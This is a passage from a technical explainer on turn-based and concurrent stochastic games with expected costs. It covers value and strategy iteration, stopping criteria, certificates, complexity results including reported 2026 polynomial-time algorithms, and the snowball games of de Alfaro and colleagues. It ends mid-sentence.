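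The value of both states is −100. The controller moves to *g* on its first 100 visits to *f* and to the target on the next. Either the opponent stops returning the token before then, which adds −100 to the total cost, or it returns the token 100 times, and those returns together add −100. A controller without memory does much worse if it cannot randomise. Always moving from *f* to the target gives a cost of 0, and always moving to *g* lets the opponent return the token forever, which makes the total cost infinite despite the negative costs along the way.

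The controller needs to count only because of the infinite charge. This game satisfies Yu's conditions, and without that charge the controller could always move to *g*. The opponent would then have to pay either 100 once or 1 forever, and it would choose to pay 100 once.

A controller that can randomise can do almost as well without counting. Suppose that on each visit to *f* it moves to the target with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise to *g*. An opponent that always returned the token would pay 999 on average, so its best reply is to pay the 100 at the first opportunity. The controller's expected cost from *f* is then −99.9. Lowering the probability of moving to the target brings the expected cost as close to −100 as desired, but if that probability is zero, the opponent can again keep the token away from the target forever.

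## How is the value calculated once it is known to be finite?

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find *W* with the deletion algorithm.
2. Give every state outside *W* the value infinity.
3. Remove every controller move that has any chance of leading out of *W*. (At states in *W*, the opponent and chance have no such moves.)
4. Solve the Bellman equations for the remaining states, with 0 at the target.

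In the running example, step 2 gives *D* the value infinity and step 3 removes "risky". Two equations remain:

*x*(*s*) = 1 + ½ · *x*(*o*)

*x*(*o*) = max(1 + *x*(*s*), 3 + *x*(*s*)).

The equations here are easy to solve by hand because it is obvious which return the opponent prefers. In a large game, we don't know in advance which moves attain the minimum and the maximum, and there are too many combinations to try. Two moves at each of 100 states already give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Value iteration avoids this search by improving a list of numbers, and strategy iteration by improving a strategy.

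### Six rounds of value iteration

The table shows value iteration starting from 0 at every state. Its last two columns show the results if a program skips the first three steps and treats *D* as a state with no further cost.

| Round | *s* | *o* | *s*, steps 1–3 skipped | *o*, steps 1–3 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
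| 5 | 4 | 6.75 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.375 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| limit | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

After *n* rounds, the number at a state is the worst-case expected cost of the next *n* moves, so it can only rise towards the value. The error halves every two rounds, because the token goes from *s* to *o* and back with probability 1/2.

If the program skips the first three steps, "risky" seems to cost 1 + 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0 = 1, because the dead end is counted as 0, and the estimate at *s* never changes again. This estimate is the value under the other convention, which counts only the cost accumulated, even if the target is never reached. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, make the same point for one player, that the smallest solution of the Bellman equations gives the value under that convention.

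### When to stop

A program has to stop after finitely many rounds, and the simplest rule is to stop when the values hardly change between rounds. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* warns that tools using this rule may return arbitrarily imprecise results.

Suppose a controller can only keep trying, and each try costs 1 and succeeds with probability one in a million. The value is 1,000,000. Value iteration starting from 0 reaches an estimate of 500,000 after about 693,000 rounds, and the next round adds only 0.5, a relative change of one in a million. A program that stops when the relative change falls below one in a million therefore returns about half the true value.

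A threshold for the absolute change can do even worse. If each try costs one ten-millionth, the value is 0.1, but the first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001. A program that stops at the first change below 0.000001 would return 0.0000001. In both cases the changes are small because the iteration converges slowly, and the estimate is still far from the value.

A second iteration, from above, bounds the error. If every starting number is at least as large as the value, the numbers remain so after each round, because raising the numbers on the right-hand side of the Bellman equations never lowers the result. The value lies between the two sequences, and the program can stop when they are close enough.

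In the running example, the more careful of the two earlier bounds on the expected cost gives both states a starting value of 18.

| Round | *s* from below | *s* from above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 4.375 | 6.25 | 1.875 |

In the first round, the equation for *o* would raise its upper estimate from 18 to 21. Since 18 is still a valid upper bound, the program keeps it. After 48 rounds, the upper and lower estimates for *s* differ by less than one millionth.

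For probabilities, 1 is always a safe upper starting number, but expected costs have no natural ceiling and still need a finite starting number. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extends a one-player method to games and arrives at essentially the bound *c* · *n*/*p*ⁿ. In the running example, that bound is 192 instead of 18, which adds only seven rounds. In the game with a one-in-a-million chance of success, each halving of the excess takes about 693,000 rounds, so a better first bound saves much more time.

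### End components

Iteration from both sides works only if the two sequences converge to the same value, and end components can prevent this. When the values are probabilities, the upper sequence gets stuck. Suppose a controller can move back and forth between two states, *p* and *q*, and can also gamble at *q*. The gamble leads to the target, to a dead end or back to *q*, with probability 1/3 each, so the controller's best chance of reaching the target is 1/2. But the upper estimates for both states stay at 1 forever, because each state can move to the other, whose estimate is also 1.

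Interval iteration, the standard one-player method, first merges such a component into a single state. Only the gamble then remains, so the upper estimates 1, 2/3, 5/9 and so on and the lower estimates 0, 1/3, 4/9 and so on both tend to 1/2.

With two players, merging can give wrong values, so *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* uses deflating instead. Each round has three parts:

- update both sequences as usual;
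- ignore the opponent moves that look bad for the opponent according to the lower estimates, and find the end components of what is left;
- in each of these components, reduce any upper estimate that exceeds what the controller could get from its best exit.

Suppose the opponent can send the token to either of two controller states. The first has an exit that reaches the target with probability 0.3, and the second has one that reaches it with probability 0.8. The controller can also send the token back from either state. The opponent should always choose the first state. Until the lower estimates distinguish the two exits, the method may treat all three states as one component and reduce their upper estimates to 0.8. This is too high for the opponent's state and the first controller state, but it is still a valid upper bound, so a wrong grouping can delay the result but not make it incorrect.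 Once the lower estimates distinguish the exits, the method drops the opponent's move to the second state and reduces the two estimates that were too high to 0.3.

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger extend this approach to accumulated costs, which previously had no stopping rule in games. They first remove the states with infinite value by analysing the graph. Under the infinite charge, the *lower* sequence can get stuck in components where moves have zero cost. The controller must eventually leave such a component because staying forever has infinite cost, so the method raises the lower estimates to the cost of the controller's lowest-cost exit, a step they call inflating.

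In the earlier game where the controller can leave from *a* at cost 3 and the opponent from *b* at cost 1, iteration from below stops at 1 for both states. If the opponent's current strategy returns the token to *a*, the only way out is the controller's exit, and inflating raises both lower estimates to 3, the correct value. If the two exit costs were swapped, the same opponent strategy would give a lower bound of only 1, which is still valid but too low for *b*, whose value is then 3.

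Their paper also contains a simpler method. The lowest cost that the controller can achieve against a fixed opponent strategy is a lower bound on the value, and the highest cost that the opponent can force against a fixed controller strategy is an upper bound. Ordinary value iteration produces the strategies, and eventually it produces optimal ones, at which point both bounds equal the value. In the running example this happens in the first round, when "safe" and the return at cost 3 both give 5. The drawback is that the program has to solve two complete one-player problems in every round.

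Tie-breaking matters here, as it did at *z*. The method changes a suggested move only if another is strictly better, so once it switches from staying to going, it does not switch back. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger prove that both methods converge, but leave experiments to later work.

### Improving a strategy instead of numbers

Strategy iteration is another name for the policy iteration described in the previous section. Finding the worst-case cost of the controller's current strategy is a one-player problem, because only the opponent still has choices. Strategy iteration ends when the controller cannot lower this cost by switching to another move.

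Suppose *s* has one more move, "direct", which costs 7 and always leads to the target. Under "direct", the worst-case costs are 7 at *s* and 10 at *o*. Using these values, "safe" would cost 1 + ½ · 10 = 6 at *s*, so the controller switches to it. The worst-case costs under "safe" are 5 at *s* and 8 at *o*. Switching back to "direct" would cost 7 at *s*, so the algorithm stops with the correct values.

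The result depends on the strategy the algorithm starts with. Suppose it starts with "risky" and the states outside *W* have not been removed. The cost is then infinite at both *s* and *o*, so the computed cost of "safe" is also 1 + ½ · ∞ = ∞. No switch lowers the computed cost, so the algorithm stops and returns infinity, although the value is 5. If it instead assigned *D* a cost of zero, the computed cost of "risky" would be 1, and the algorithm would again stop at "risky".

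Starting with the rank-lowering strategy that wins from every state in *W* avoids both errors. Its worst-case cost is finite everywhere in *W*, and each later strategy also reaches the target with probability one. To see why the later strategies do so, let *x* be the costs under the old strategy, and suppose each switch improves on *x* by at least ε. On average, the sum of the cost paid so far and the value of *x* at the current state never rises, whatever the opponent does, and it falls by at least ε at every visit to a state where the controller has switched. Since the sum cannot become negative, the expected number of such visits is at most *x*(start)/ε. The visits therefore end with probability one, and the controller then follows the old strategy, which reaches the target with probability one.

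Each switch lowers the cost at some state and raises it at none, so no strategy occurs twice. There are finitely many memoryless strategies, so the process ends. The final costs solve the Bellman equations, and no finite solution of those equations exceeds the value. The final costs are also the worst-case costs of a strategy, so they cannot be below the value. They therefore equal the value.

The same precaution applies to probabilities. *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a strategy that almost surely reaches either the target or a state from which the target cannot be reached. Older versions instead changed the game by adding a tiny chance of stopping to every move, so that all play would end. That chance must be smaller than (1/4)ⁿ for *n* states, which at 27 states is already below the precision of ordinary computer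 arithmetic. *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki, 2021) gives a scheme that covers the known strategy improvement algorithms and works without this change.

If strategy iteration has to stop early, it normally gives only an upper bound on the cost, which is the cost of the current controller strategy. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger add a lower bound by fixing the opponent's best reply and calculating how well the controller could do against it. In the example with "direct", the first upper bound is 7. The opponent's best reply is to charge 3 for each return, and the lowest cost against that is 5, so after one round the value is known to lie between 5 and 7. Letting both players improve their strategies in turn is not a safe shortcut, because the strategies can repeat in a cycle.

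### How the methods compare in practice

The published comparisons measure the time needed to calculate probabilities of arrival, so they are only a rough guide to expected costs.

*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* compared its value iteration with error bounds to the version without them in PRISM-games, the branch of PRISM for stochastic games. On a model with 62,245 states, both took 8 seconds for one question and 4 seconds for another. On a cloud computing model with 34,954 states, PRISM-games took 6 seconds and the method with bounds took 59, because it had to deflate thousands of components. A variant that simulates plays and updates only the states it meets took 4 seconds on that model and visited only 570 states.

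Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues later tested a much wider range of methods on 34 models, with a precision of one millionth and a limit of 15 minutes. Their version of value iteration with bounds needed only 2 seconds for the cloud model. They also tested quadratic programming, which turns the whole game into one optimisation problem. The objective is zero exactly when the number at every state equals the number for one of that state's moves.

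The table gives some of their running times in seconds. A dash means the method did not finish in time, and "by parts" means the program solves the strongly connected parts of the graph one at a time, starting nearest the target.

| Model | States | Value iteration with bounds | Strategy iteration | Strategy iteration by parts | Quadratic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot, 10 × 10 grid | 400,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 98 |
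| robot, 15 × 15 grid | 480,464 | – | 825 | – | – |
| 1,000 small end components | 3,002 | 151 | – | 3 | 7 |
| one large end component | 20,003 | 226 | – | – | – |
| chain with many random loops | 61 | – | – | – | under 1 |

No method is best on every model, and a model's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. All three families solved another question about the same 15 × 15 robot grid within seconds, but most of them failed on the chain with 61 states. Strategy iteration failed on that chain only because PRISM calculates the cost of a fixed pair of strategies by value iteration. Quadratic programming had a separate problem with small numbers, and gave a wrong answer when Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues made the chain slightly longer.

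Value iteration without bounds finished on all 34 models, but its answer was wrong by more than 0.1 on three of them, including the 61-state chain. The run on the chain took less than a second.

Solving a game one component at a time can also cause errors to build up. Value iteration passes a small error from each component to the next, and in a chain of many small components the program stopped making progress at the fifteenth. Strategy iteration avoided this because it solved each component exactly.

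At the time of the comparison, PRISM-games 3.0 offered only value iteration without guarantees for these games, so Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues added the other methods themselves. PRISM already had interval iteration for models with one player. Of the older programs for games, GIST handles only qualitative questions, such as who can win with probability one, and GAVS+ is mainly for teaching.

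### Probabilities known only within limits

All these methods need exact probabilities. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) lets a model specify linear limits instead, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". For a worst-case answer, the opponent picks the probabilities within those limits each time. The opponent has infinitely many choices, but only the corners of the permitted region matter, because an average always reaches its maximum at a corner. The game therefore reduces to an ordinary finite one.

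If the safe move in the running example succeeds with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the opponent always picks 0.4, and the formula 4/*q* − 3 gives a value of 7. If the range started at 0, the opponent could make every attempt fail. Then *s* would no longer be in *W*, and its value would be infinite.

### Letting a second program check the answer

Even a method with proven bounds can give a wrong result if the program implementing it has a bug or rounds badly. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues therefore have the program output a certificate with its result, a short proof that a much simpler program can check. Their certificates cover one-player models and use the infinite charge.

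To certify an upper bound on the lowest expected cost, the program gives each state a number *x* and a rank. Wherever *x* is finite, the checker looks for a move with two properties:

- its cost plus the average *x* of its successors is at most *x* at the state;
- at least one of its successors has a lower rank.

In the running example with the opponent's return cost fixed at 3, the certificate assigns *s* the number 5 and rank 1, and *o* the number 8 and rank 2. The target's number and rank are both 0, and those of *D* are both infinity. At *s*, "safe" passes because 1 + ½ · 8 = 5 and the target has a lower rank than *s*. At *o*, the return passes because 3 + 5 = 8 and *s* has a lower rank than *o*.

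The ranks rule out false solutions. At *z*, the number 1/2 satisfies the first condition if the controller stays at zero cost. But the checker rejects the claim because staying leads only back to *z*, which cannot have a lower rank than itself, and going costs more than 1/2.

For a lower bound, the cost of every move plus the average *x* of its successors must be at least the *x* of the current state. A certificate that a state has infinite cost must also include a second kind of rank, which proves that the state is outside *W*, meaning that the controller cannot reach the target from there with probability one. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues found this part surprisingly hard to design.

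Even a tiny rounding error can invalidate a certificate. If each attempt in a game costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.3, the value satisfies *x* = 2 + 0.7*x*, so it is 20/3. Rounding this up to 6.6667 gives a number that passes the check for an upper bound, because 2 + 0.7 · 6.6667 = 6.66669 is smaller than 6.6667, but 6.6666 fails because the right-hand side is then 6.66662, which is larger. One remedy is to round all upper estimates up and all lower estimates down. Another is to mix each new estimate with the previous one, which makes the sequence less sensitive to rounding but slows it down. The checker uses exact fractions.

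Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues added certificates to Storm, another widely used program for probabilistic model checking, and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that a separate checker is correct. Checking certificates also helped them find mistakes in their own code. They then used the method to formally certify, for the first time, the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

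Two such certificates are enough for a game. One certifies an upper bound on the cost the opponent can force against a fixed controller strategy. The other certifies a lower bound on the cost the controller can achieve against a fixed opponent strategy. In the running example, both bounds are 5.

A pair of optimal strategies can also serve as a certificate. For reachability probabilities, Auger and colleagues point out that a checker can solve the linear equations for the two strategies, find the states with value zero from the graph, and verify that neither player has a better move, all in polynomial time. For expected costs in *W*, the checker must instead verify that the controller's strategy reaches the target with probability one, which takes a single round of the deletion algorithm. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies certificates for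 a broader class of winning conditions that includes reachability.

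## How hard is the exact calculation in theory?

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, which here includes the digits of the costs and probabilities. The deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time, so deciding whether the expected-cost value is finite has long been easy in theory. Nobody knew a polynomial-time method for calculating the value itself until 2026.

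Value iteration does not run in polynomial time. One example is the game of tossing a coin until it shows *n* heads in a row, where each toss costs 1. Starting from zero, the estimate is at most *k* after *k* rounds. For *n* = 30, the game has only 31 states but its value is 2,147,483,646, so the estimate is still less than half the value after a billion rounds.

When both players use their optimal memoryless strategies, the values solve a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state. The values are therefore fractions whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the length of the input, so writing them down is not what makes the exact calculation hard.

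### Short proofs for both answers

Complexity theorists usually study the threshold question, a yes-or-no version of the problem that consists of deciding whether *v*(*s*) is at most *r*. An algorithm for this question can also find the exact value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Two different fractions with denominators up to *q* differ by at least 1/*q*², so the search can stop once the range is shorter than that, because it then contains only one such fraction. If the value and its denominator are both at most 1,000, about 30 questions are enough.

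A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. In *The complexity of stochastic games*, Condon proved that the threshold question for the probability of arrival is in both classes, using memoryless strategies as the proofs. The same argument works for expected costs, where a controller strategy proves a "yes" and an opponent strategy proves a "no".

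To check such a proof, a program has to solve the one-player problem that remains. It can do so by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Against an opponent who always charges 3, and with "risky" already deleted, the controller's lowest costs are the largest numbers that satisfy

*x*(*s*) ≤ 1 + ½ · *x*(*o*) and *x*(*o*) ≤ 3 + *x*(*s*),

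which are 5 and 8. If the opponent can also choose the cheaper return, *x*(*o*) must be at most 1 + *x*(*s*) *or* at most 3 + *x*(*s*). A linear program can demand that several inequalities hold together, but it cannot demand that at least one of them holds. Here it is obvious which one matters. In a large game it is not, and this is why the standard method for one player does not carry over to two.

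If a problem in both NP and coNP were among the hardest in NP, the two classes would be equal, and most researchers believe they are not. This made the lack of a known polynomial algorithm for these games more puzzling. In *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues counted them among the rare combinatorial problems in both classes for which the existence of a polynomial algorithm was a major open question.

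### Ludwig's randomised method

Walter Ludwig found a faster method than trying all strategies in 1995. Suppose each controller state in *W* has two moves, and the algorithm starts with a strategy that wins from every state there. It then

1. picks a controller state at random and fixes the current move there;
2. solves the smaller game that results, by the same method;
3. checks whether switching the fixed move would lower the cost, and stops if it would not;
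4. otherwise makes the switch and continues from the better strategy.

Picking the state at random saves time. Each controller state has a lowest cost that the controller can achieve without changing its move there, and step 2 finds this cost for the picked state. If the switch in step 4 achieves a lower cost, the algorithm can rule out the old move at every state whose lowest cost is at least as high as the picked state's. Because the pick is random, a successful switch settles about half of the remaining choices on average.

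With *n* controller states, the expected number of strategies that the algorithm evaluates is at most the sum of C(*n*, *k*)/*k*! over *k* from 0 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* states. For *n* = 100, this bound is about 28 million, compared with about 10³⁰ strategies in total. The sum grows roughly like e^(2√*n*), which is subexponential (slower than any exponential function of *n*) but faster than any polynomial.

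Without randomness the worst case remained exponential for three more decades.

### Several games, one difficulty

In a mean-payoff game, play never ends and only the long-run average payment per move counts. Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, studied such games without chance. They placed the decision problem in both NP and coNP and showed how to turn it into one of Condon's games.

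In the other direction, arrival probabilities are a special case of mean payoffs in games with chance. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the construction. Once the token reaches the target, it stays there forever and earns 1 on each move, while every other move earns nothing. The long-run average is 1 if the token arrives and 0 if it does not, so the expected average is the probability of arrival.

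Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, showed that the two problems are equivalent, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for either gives one for the other. This holds even if the numbers in the mean-payoff game must be small. Chance makes large numbers unnecessary, since thirty coin tosses can produce a probability of about one in a billion. Andersson and Miltersen (2009) showed that further types of game are also equivalent, including discounted games, where each payment counts slightly less than the one before.

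### From expected cost to a long-run average

Expected-cost games belong with this family too. Suppose first that every move before arrival has a positive cost. To ask whether *v*(*s*) is at most *r*, add one move that sends the token from the target back to *s* with a payment of −*r*. The controller now wants a low long-run average, and

*v*(*s*) ≤ *r* if and only if the controller can keep the long-run average at or below zero.

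If *v*(*s*) ≤ *r*, the controller plays its optimal memoryless strategy. Each trip to the target then has an expected cost of at most *r*, and the return subtracts *r*. The trips have a finite expected length, so the average cost per move is at most zero.

If *v*(*s*) > *r*, the opponent plays an optimal memoryless strategy or, outside *W*, a memoryless strategy that always leaves some chance of missing the target. The controller then faces a one-player problem, where memory doesn't help. If the controller's strategy always reaches the target, each round trip has a positive expected cost, so the average cost is positive. If the strategy has any chance of missing the target on a trip, it eventually does so with probability one. Every move after that costs at least some fixed positive amount, so the average is also positive.

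In the running example, *D* has to be deleted first. Otherwise the controller could keep playing "risky" until the token fell into *D*, where staying costs nothing and the average is zero, and the test would return "yes" even for *r* = 2. After the deletion, a round trip takes four moves on average: two from *s*, one from *o* and the return from the target, counting the random step as part of the move at *s*. The long-run average is therefore (5 − *r*)/4.

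| *r* | Expected cost of a round trip | Long-run average per move | Is *v*(*s*) ≤ *r*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | −1/4 | yes |

Free moves inside *W* cause the same kind of error. At *z*, the controller can stay for free or leave at cost 1. The value is 1, but the controller can keep the average at zero by never leaving, so the test would wrongly return "yes" for *r* = 1/2.

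We can handle free moves as before, by adding a small surcharge δ to every step. Suppose that *v*(*s*) is either at most *r* or at least *r* + *g*, and that an optimal controller strategy takes at most *N* steps on average. We set δ = *g*/(2*N*) and ask whether the value with the surcharge is at most *r* + *g*/2. If *v*(*s*) ≤ *r*, the surcharge adds at most *g*/2, so the answer is "yes". Otherwise, the value is at least *r* + *g* even without the surcharge, so the answer is "no". Although *N* may be exponentially large and *g* exponentially small, δ can be written with a polynomial number of digits.

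Expected costs are no easier to compute than probabilities. A reachability game that ends with probability one, either at the target or in a dead end, becomes an expected-cost game if the dead end leads to the target at a cost of 1 and all other moves are free. The expected cost is then the probability of reaching the dead end, so the game's value is one minus the reachability value. Adding a tiny chance of stopping to every move, as older versions of strategy iteration did, turns any reachability game into one that ends with probability one. A polynomial-time algorithm for expected costs would therefore also have settled Condon's problem.

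### The results of 2026

In July 2026, a new analysis improved the bound for Random-Action-Removal, a randomised form of strategy iteration related to Ludwig's method, to e^O(√(*n* ln(*m*/*n*))) for *n* states and *m* moves. The older bound had *m*/√*n* in place of *m*/*n*. With two moves per state, the logarithm is now constant instead of growing with *n*.

*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) recounts that Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first deterministic subexponential algorithm the same year. That bound was superseded early that autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, an event Fortnow (2026) discusses in *Open No More*. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a family of these manuscripts on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

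The manuscript that matters most here, dated 5 October, covers turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games. The payments are whole numbers in binary and the probabilities are fractions. According to Lu and colleagues, the algorithm finds every state with a value of at least zero in 2^O((log *L*)²) steps, where *L* is the length of the input. With all signs reversed, that is exactly the question that the return move produces, so the algorithm also answers the threshold question for expected costs. (If *r* or the costs are fractions, multiplying every payment by a common denominator makes them whole.)

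Such a bound is called quasipolynomial. The table compares typical bounds for an input of size *L*, with all constants left out.

| *L* | Polynomial, *L*³ | Quasipolynomial, 2^((log₂ *L*)²) | Subexponential, 2^√*L* | Exponential, 2^*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2³² | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

The quasipolynomial bound beats the subexponential one only for large inputs, and by then both are far beyond any computer. Their interest is theoretical.

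Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently proved a quasipolynomial bound for Condon's games by a more general method. If every move has at least a chance γ of ending the game, one round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − γ. Each round therefore applies a contraction, and the game's values are the only point it leaves unchanged. Value iteration can take about 1/γ rounds, which is exponential when γ is around 1/2ⁿ.

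Their algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the unknown point and shortens every side by one eighth in each round. Shrinking the sides from 1 to one millionth takes 104 rounds, whatever γ is. The hard part is knowing which end of each side to cut. A cut loses the point only if the point lies in the eighth that is removed, so the algorithm needs a reliable answer only when the point is that close to an end. It gets a weak answer by splitting the coordinates into two halves and solving each half by the same method, then combines many weak answers by majority vote. Because the number of coordinates at least halves at every level, the recursion is shallow, and the exponent in the running time grows only like the square of the logarithm of the number of coordinates.

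Two further results followed in November.

On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts explains that the number of arithmetic operations in earlier, weakly polynomial methods may grow with the number of digits in the data, whereas in a strongly polynomial method it depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. The new algorithm applies directly to expected-cost problems with one player, and so to checking strategies in a game, but it does not by itself handle the "or" that a second player introduces.

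On 28 November, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, the turn-based games treated so far. The result applies to more than one type of payoff because, by the older equivalences, a polynomial-time algorithm for either general mean payoffs or probabilities of arrival gives one for the other. This gives a positive answer to the question that Condon's paper left open in 1992.

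### What follows for expected costs

The return move and the surcharge turn each threshold question into a mean-payoff game of polynomial size, and answering polynomially many of these questions gives the exact value. The value, like *W*, can therefore be computed in polynomial time, though the procedure is much longer.

Once the values are known, finding an optimal controller strategy takes little extra work. We keep only the controller moves that attain the minimum in the Bellman equations and run the deletion algorithm on the reduced game. Some optimal strategy uses only these moves and wins from every state in *W*, so the algorithm deletes no states, and the rank-lowering strategy in the reduced game is also optimal. At *z*, staying and going both attain the minimum of 1, and the rank-lowering strategy is to go. In mean-payoff games, by contrast, knowing the values does not make the strategies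 easier to find (*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, 2026).

The new algorithm also improves on the pseudo-polynomial method of Brihaye and colleagues for deciding whether a value is −∞ in a game without chance. That decision amounts to solving a mean-payoff game. Zwick and Paterson reduced mean-payoff games to Condon's games, so the decision can now be made in polynomial time as well.

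Also in November, Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games with few chance states. With *k* chance states, it solves a game exactly in *N*^O(2ᵏ) operations, where *N* measures the number of states and moves. For fixed *k* this is strongly polynomial, and the payments and probabilities may be arbitrary real numbers. The return move used to turn an expected-cost problem into a mean-payoff game adds no chance state, so *k* stays the same.

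The method removes one chance state at a time. It replaces the state with an exit of unknown value *x*, solves the rest of the game, and looks for the *x* that equals the average value of the state's successors. The running example, which has one chance state left after the deletion, illustrates this with costs in place of mean payoffs. If the remaining cost at that state is *x*, then *s* has value 1 + *x* and *o* has value 4 + *x*. The average over the successors is (4 + *x*)/2, which equals *x* when *x* = 4, so *s* has value 5.

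In a larger game, the solver has to compare expressions that contain *x* before the value of *x* is known. Each comparison may require another full run of the solver for games with one fewer chance state. If that solver takes *T* operations, the new one can take about *T*², so each additional chance state doubles the exponent. For *k* chance states, this gives a factor of 2ᵏ in the exponent, which is 1,024 when *k* = 10.

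## What changes when both players move at the same time?

In a concurrent game, both players choose a move at the same time without seeing each other's choice. The two moves together determine the probability of each possible next state.

The worst-case expected cost is still finite exactly in *W*, but the controller may now have to randomise to win from there. A state outside *W* can also now have reachability value one, though its expected-cost value is still infinite. In 1998, de Alfaro and colleagues illustrated both changes with games about snowballs.

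### One snowball, two windows

In each round, the controller throws a snowball at the left or right window while the opponent stands behind one of them. If the snowball hits the opponent, the token moves to the target. Otherwise, they play another round.

If the controller uses a deterministic strategy, the opponent can work out every throw in advance and always stand behind the other window. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin before each throw to choose the window, the opponent may know this but cannot predict how the coin will land. Each throw then hits with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does, so the controller eventually hits with probability one, after two throws on average.

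If each throw costs 1, the value is 2. The controller cannot do better, because an opponent that also picks its window with a fair coin makes every throw hit with probability 1/2. A biased coin does worse. If the controller throws left with probability 0.9, the opponent can always stand on the right, and a hit then takes ten throws on average.

If the first miss ended the game instead, the reachability value would be 1/2, even though nothing in the rules is random. In a turn-based game without chance, the value is always 0 or 1.

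### One snowball and a run for home

In the second game, hide-or-run, the controller is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and the opponent has a single snowball.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Controller hides | another round | controller gets home |
| Controller runs | controller gets home | controller is hit and never gets home |

Suppose the controller runs with probability *e* in each round. If the opponent throws in the first round, it hits with probability *e*. If it plans to throw later, the controller may already be home by then, so the risk is smaller. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate the exact probability of getting home against an opponent that throws with probability *x* in each round:

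1 − *xe* / (*e* + *x*(1 − *e*)).

The probability of reaching the target is lowest at *x* = 1, where it equals 1 − *e*. The controller can make *e* as small as it likes, so the reachability value is one.

No strategy guarantees the controller a win with probability 1. If the controller never runs while the opponent waits, the opponent can wait forever. Otherwise, the opponent can wait until the first round in which the controller might run, and throw then. The hiding state is therefore limit-sure winning but not almost-sure winning, which cannot happen in finite turn-based games.

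A stronger guarantee also takes longer. If the opponent never throws, the controller hides for 1/*e* rounds on average, which is 100 rounds for a 99% guarantee and a million for 99.9999%.

### Finding the almost-sure winning states

The algorithm of de Alfaro and colleagues deletes states in rounds, as in turn-based games, but it must also track the controller's moves.

1. Find *C*, the largest set of remaining non-target states in which the opponent can hold the token forever.
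2. If *C* is empty, stop. The states that are left form *W*.
3. Otherwise delete *C*, along with every controller move that could lead to a deleted state against some opponent move. Delete any state where the controller has no moves left, and repeat until nothing changes. Then return to step 1.

To find *C*, the algorithm starts with all the remaining non-target states. It removes any state where the opponent has no single move that keeps the token in the set against every remaining controller move, and repeats this until no more states can be removed.

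In the window game, standing on the left lets the opponent keep the token in place only if the controller throws right, and standing on the right works only if the controller throws left. Neither position works against both throws, so the algorithm removes the state, which leaves *C* empty and every state in *W*.

In hide-or-run, the first *C* contains only the dead end where the controller has been hit. Running could lead there, so the algorithm deletes that move. Hiding is then the controller's only move, and the opponent can keep the token in the hiding state by waiting. The second *C* therefore contains only the hiding state, and removing it leaves only the target.

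The winning strategy in *W* is to choose uniformly at random among the surviving moves, which never lead out of *W*. The order in which the last pass strikes out states gives each state a rank, with the target at rank 0. For every opponent move, at least one surviving controller move has a positive probability of lowering the rank. The controller doesn't know which move that is when it chooses, so it plays every surviving move with positive probability.

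Let *m* be the largest number of surviving controller moves at any state, *p* the smallest probability on any branch in *W*, and *k* the highest rank. In each round the rank falls with probability at least *p*/*m*, so from every state in *W*

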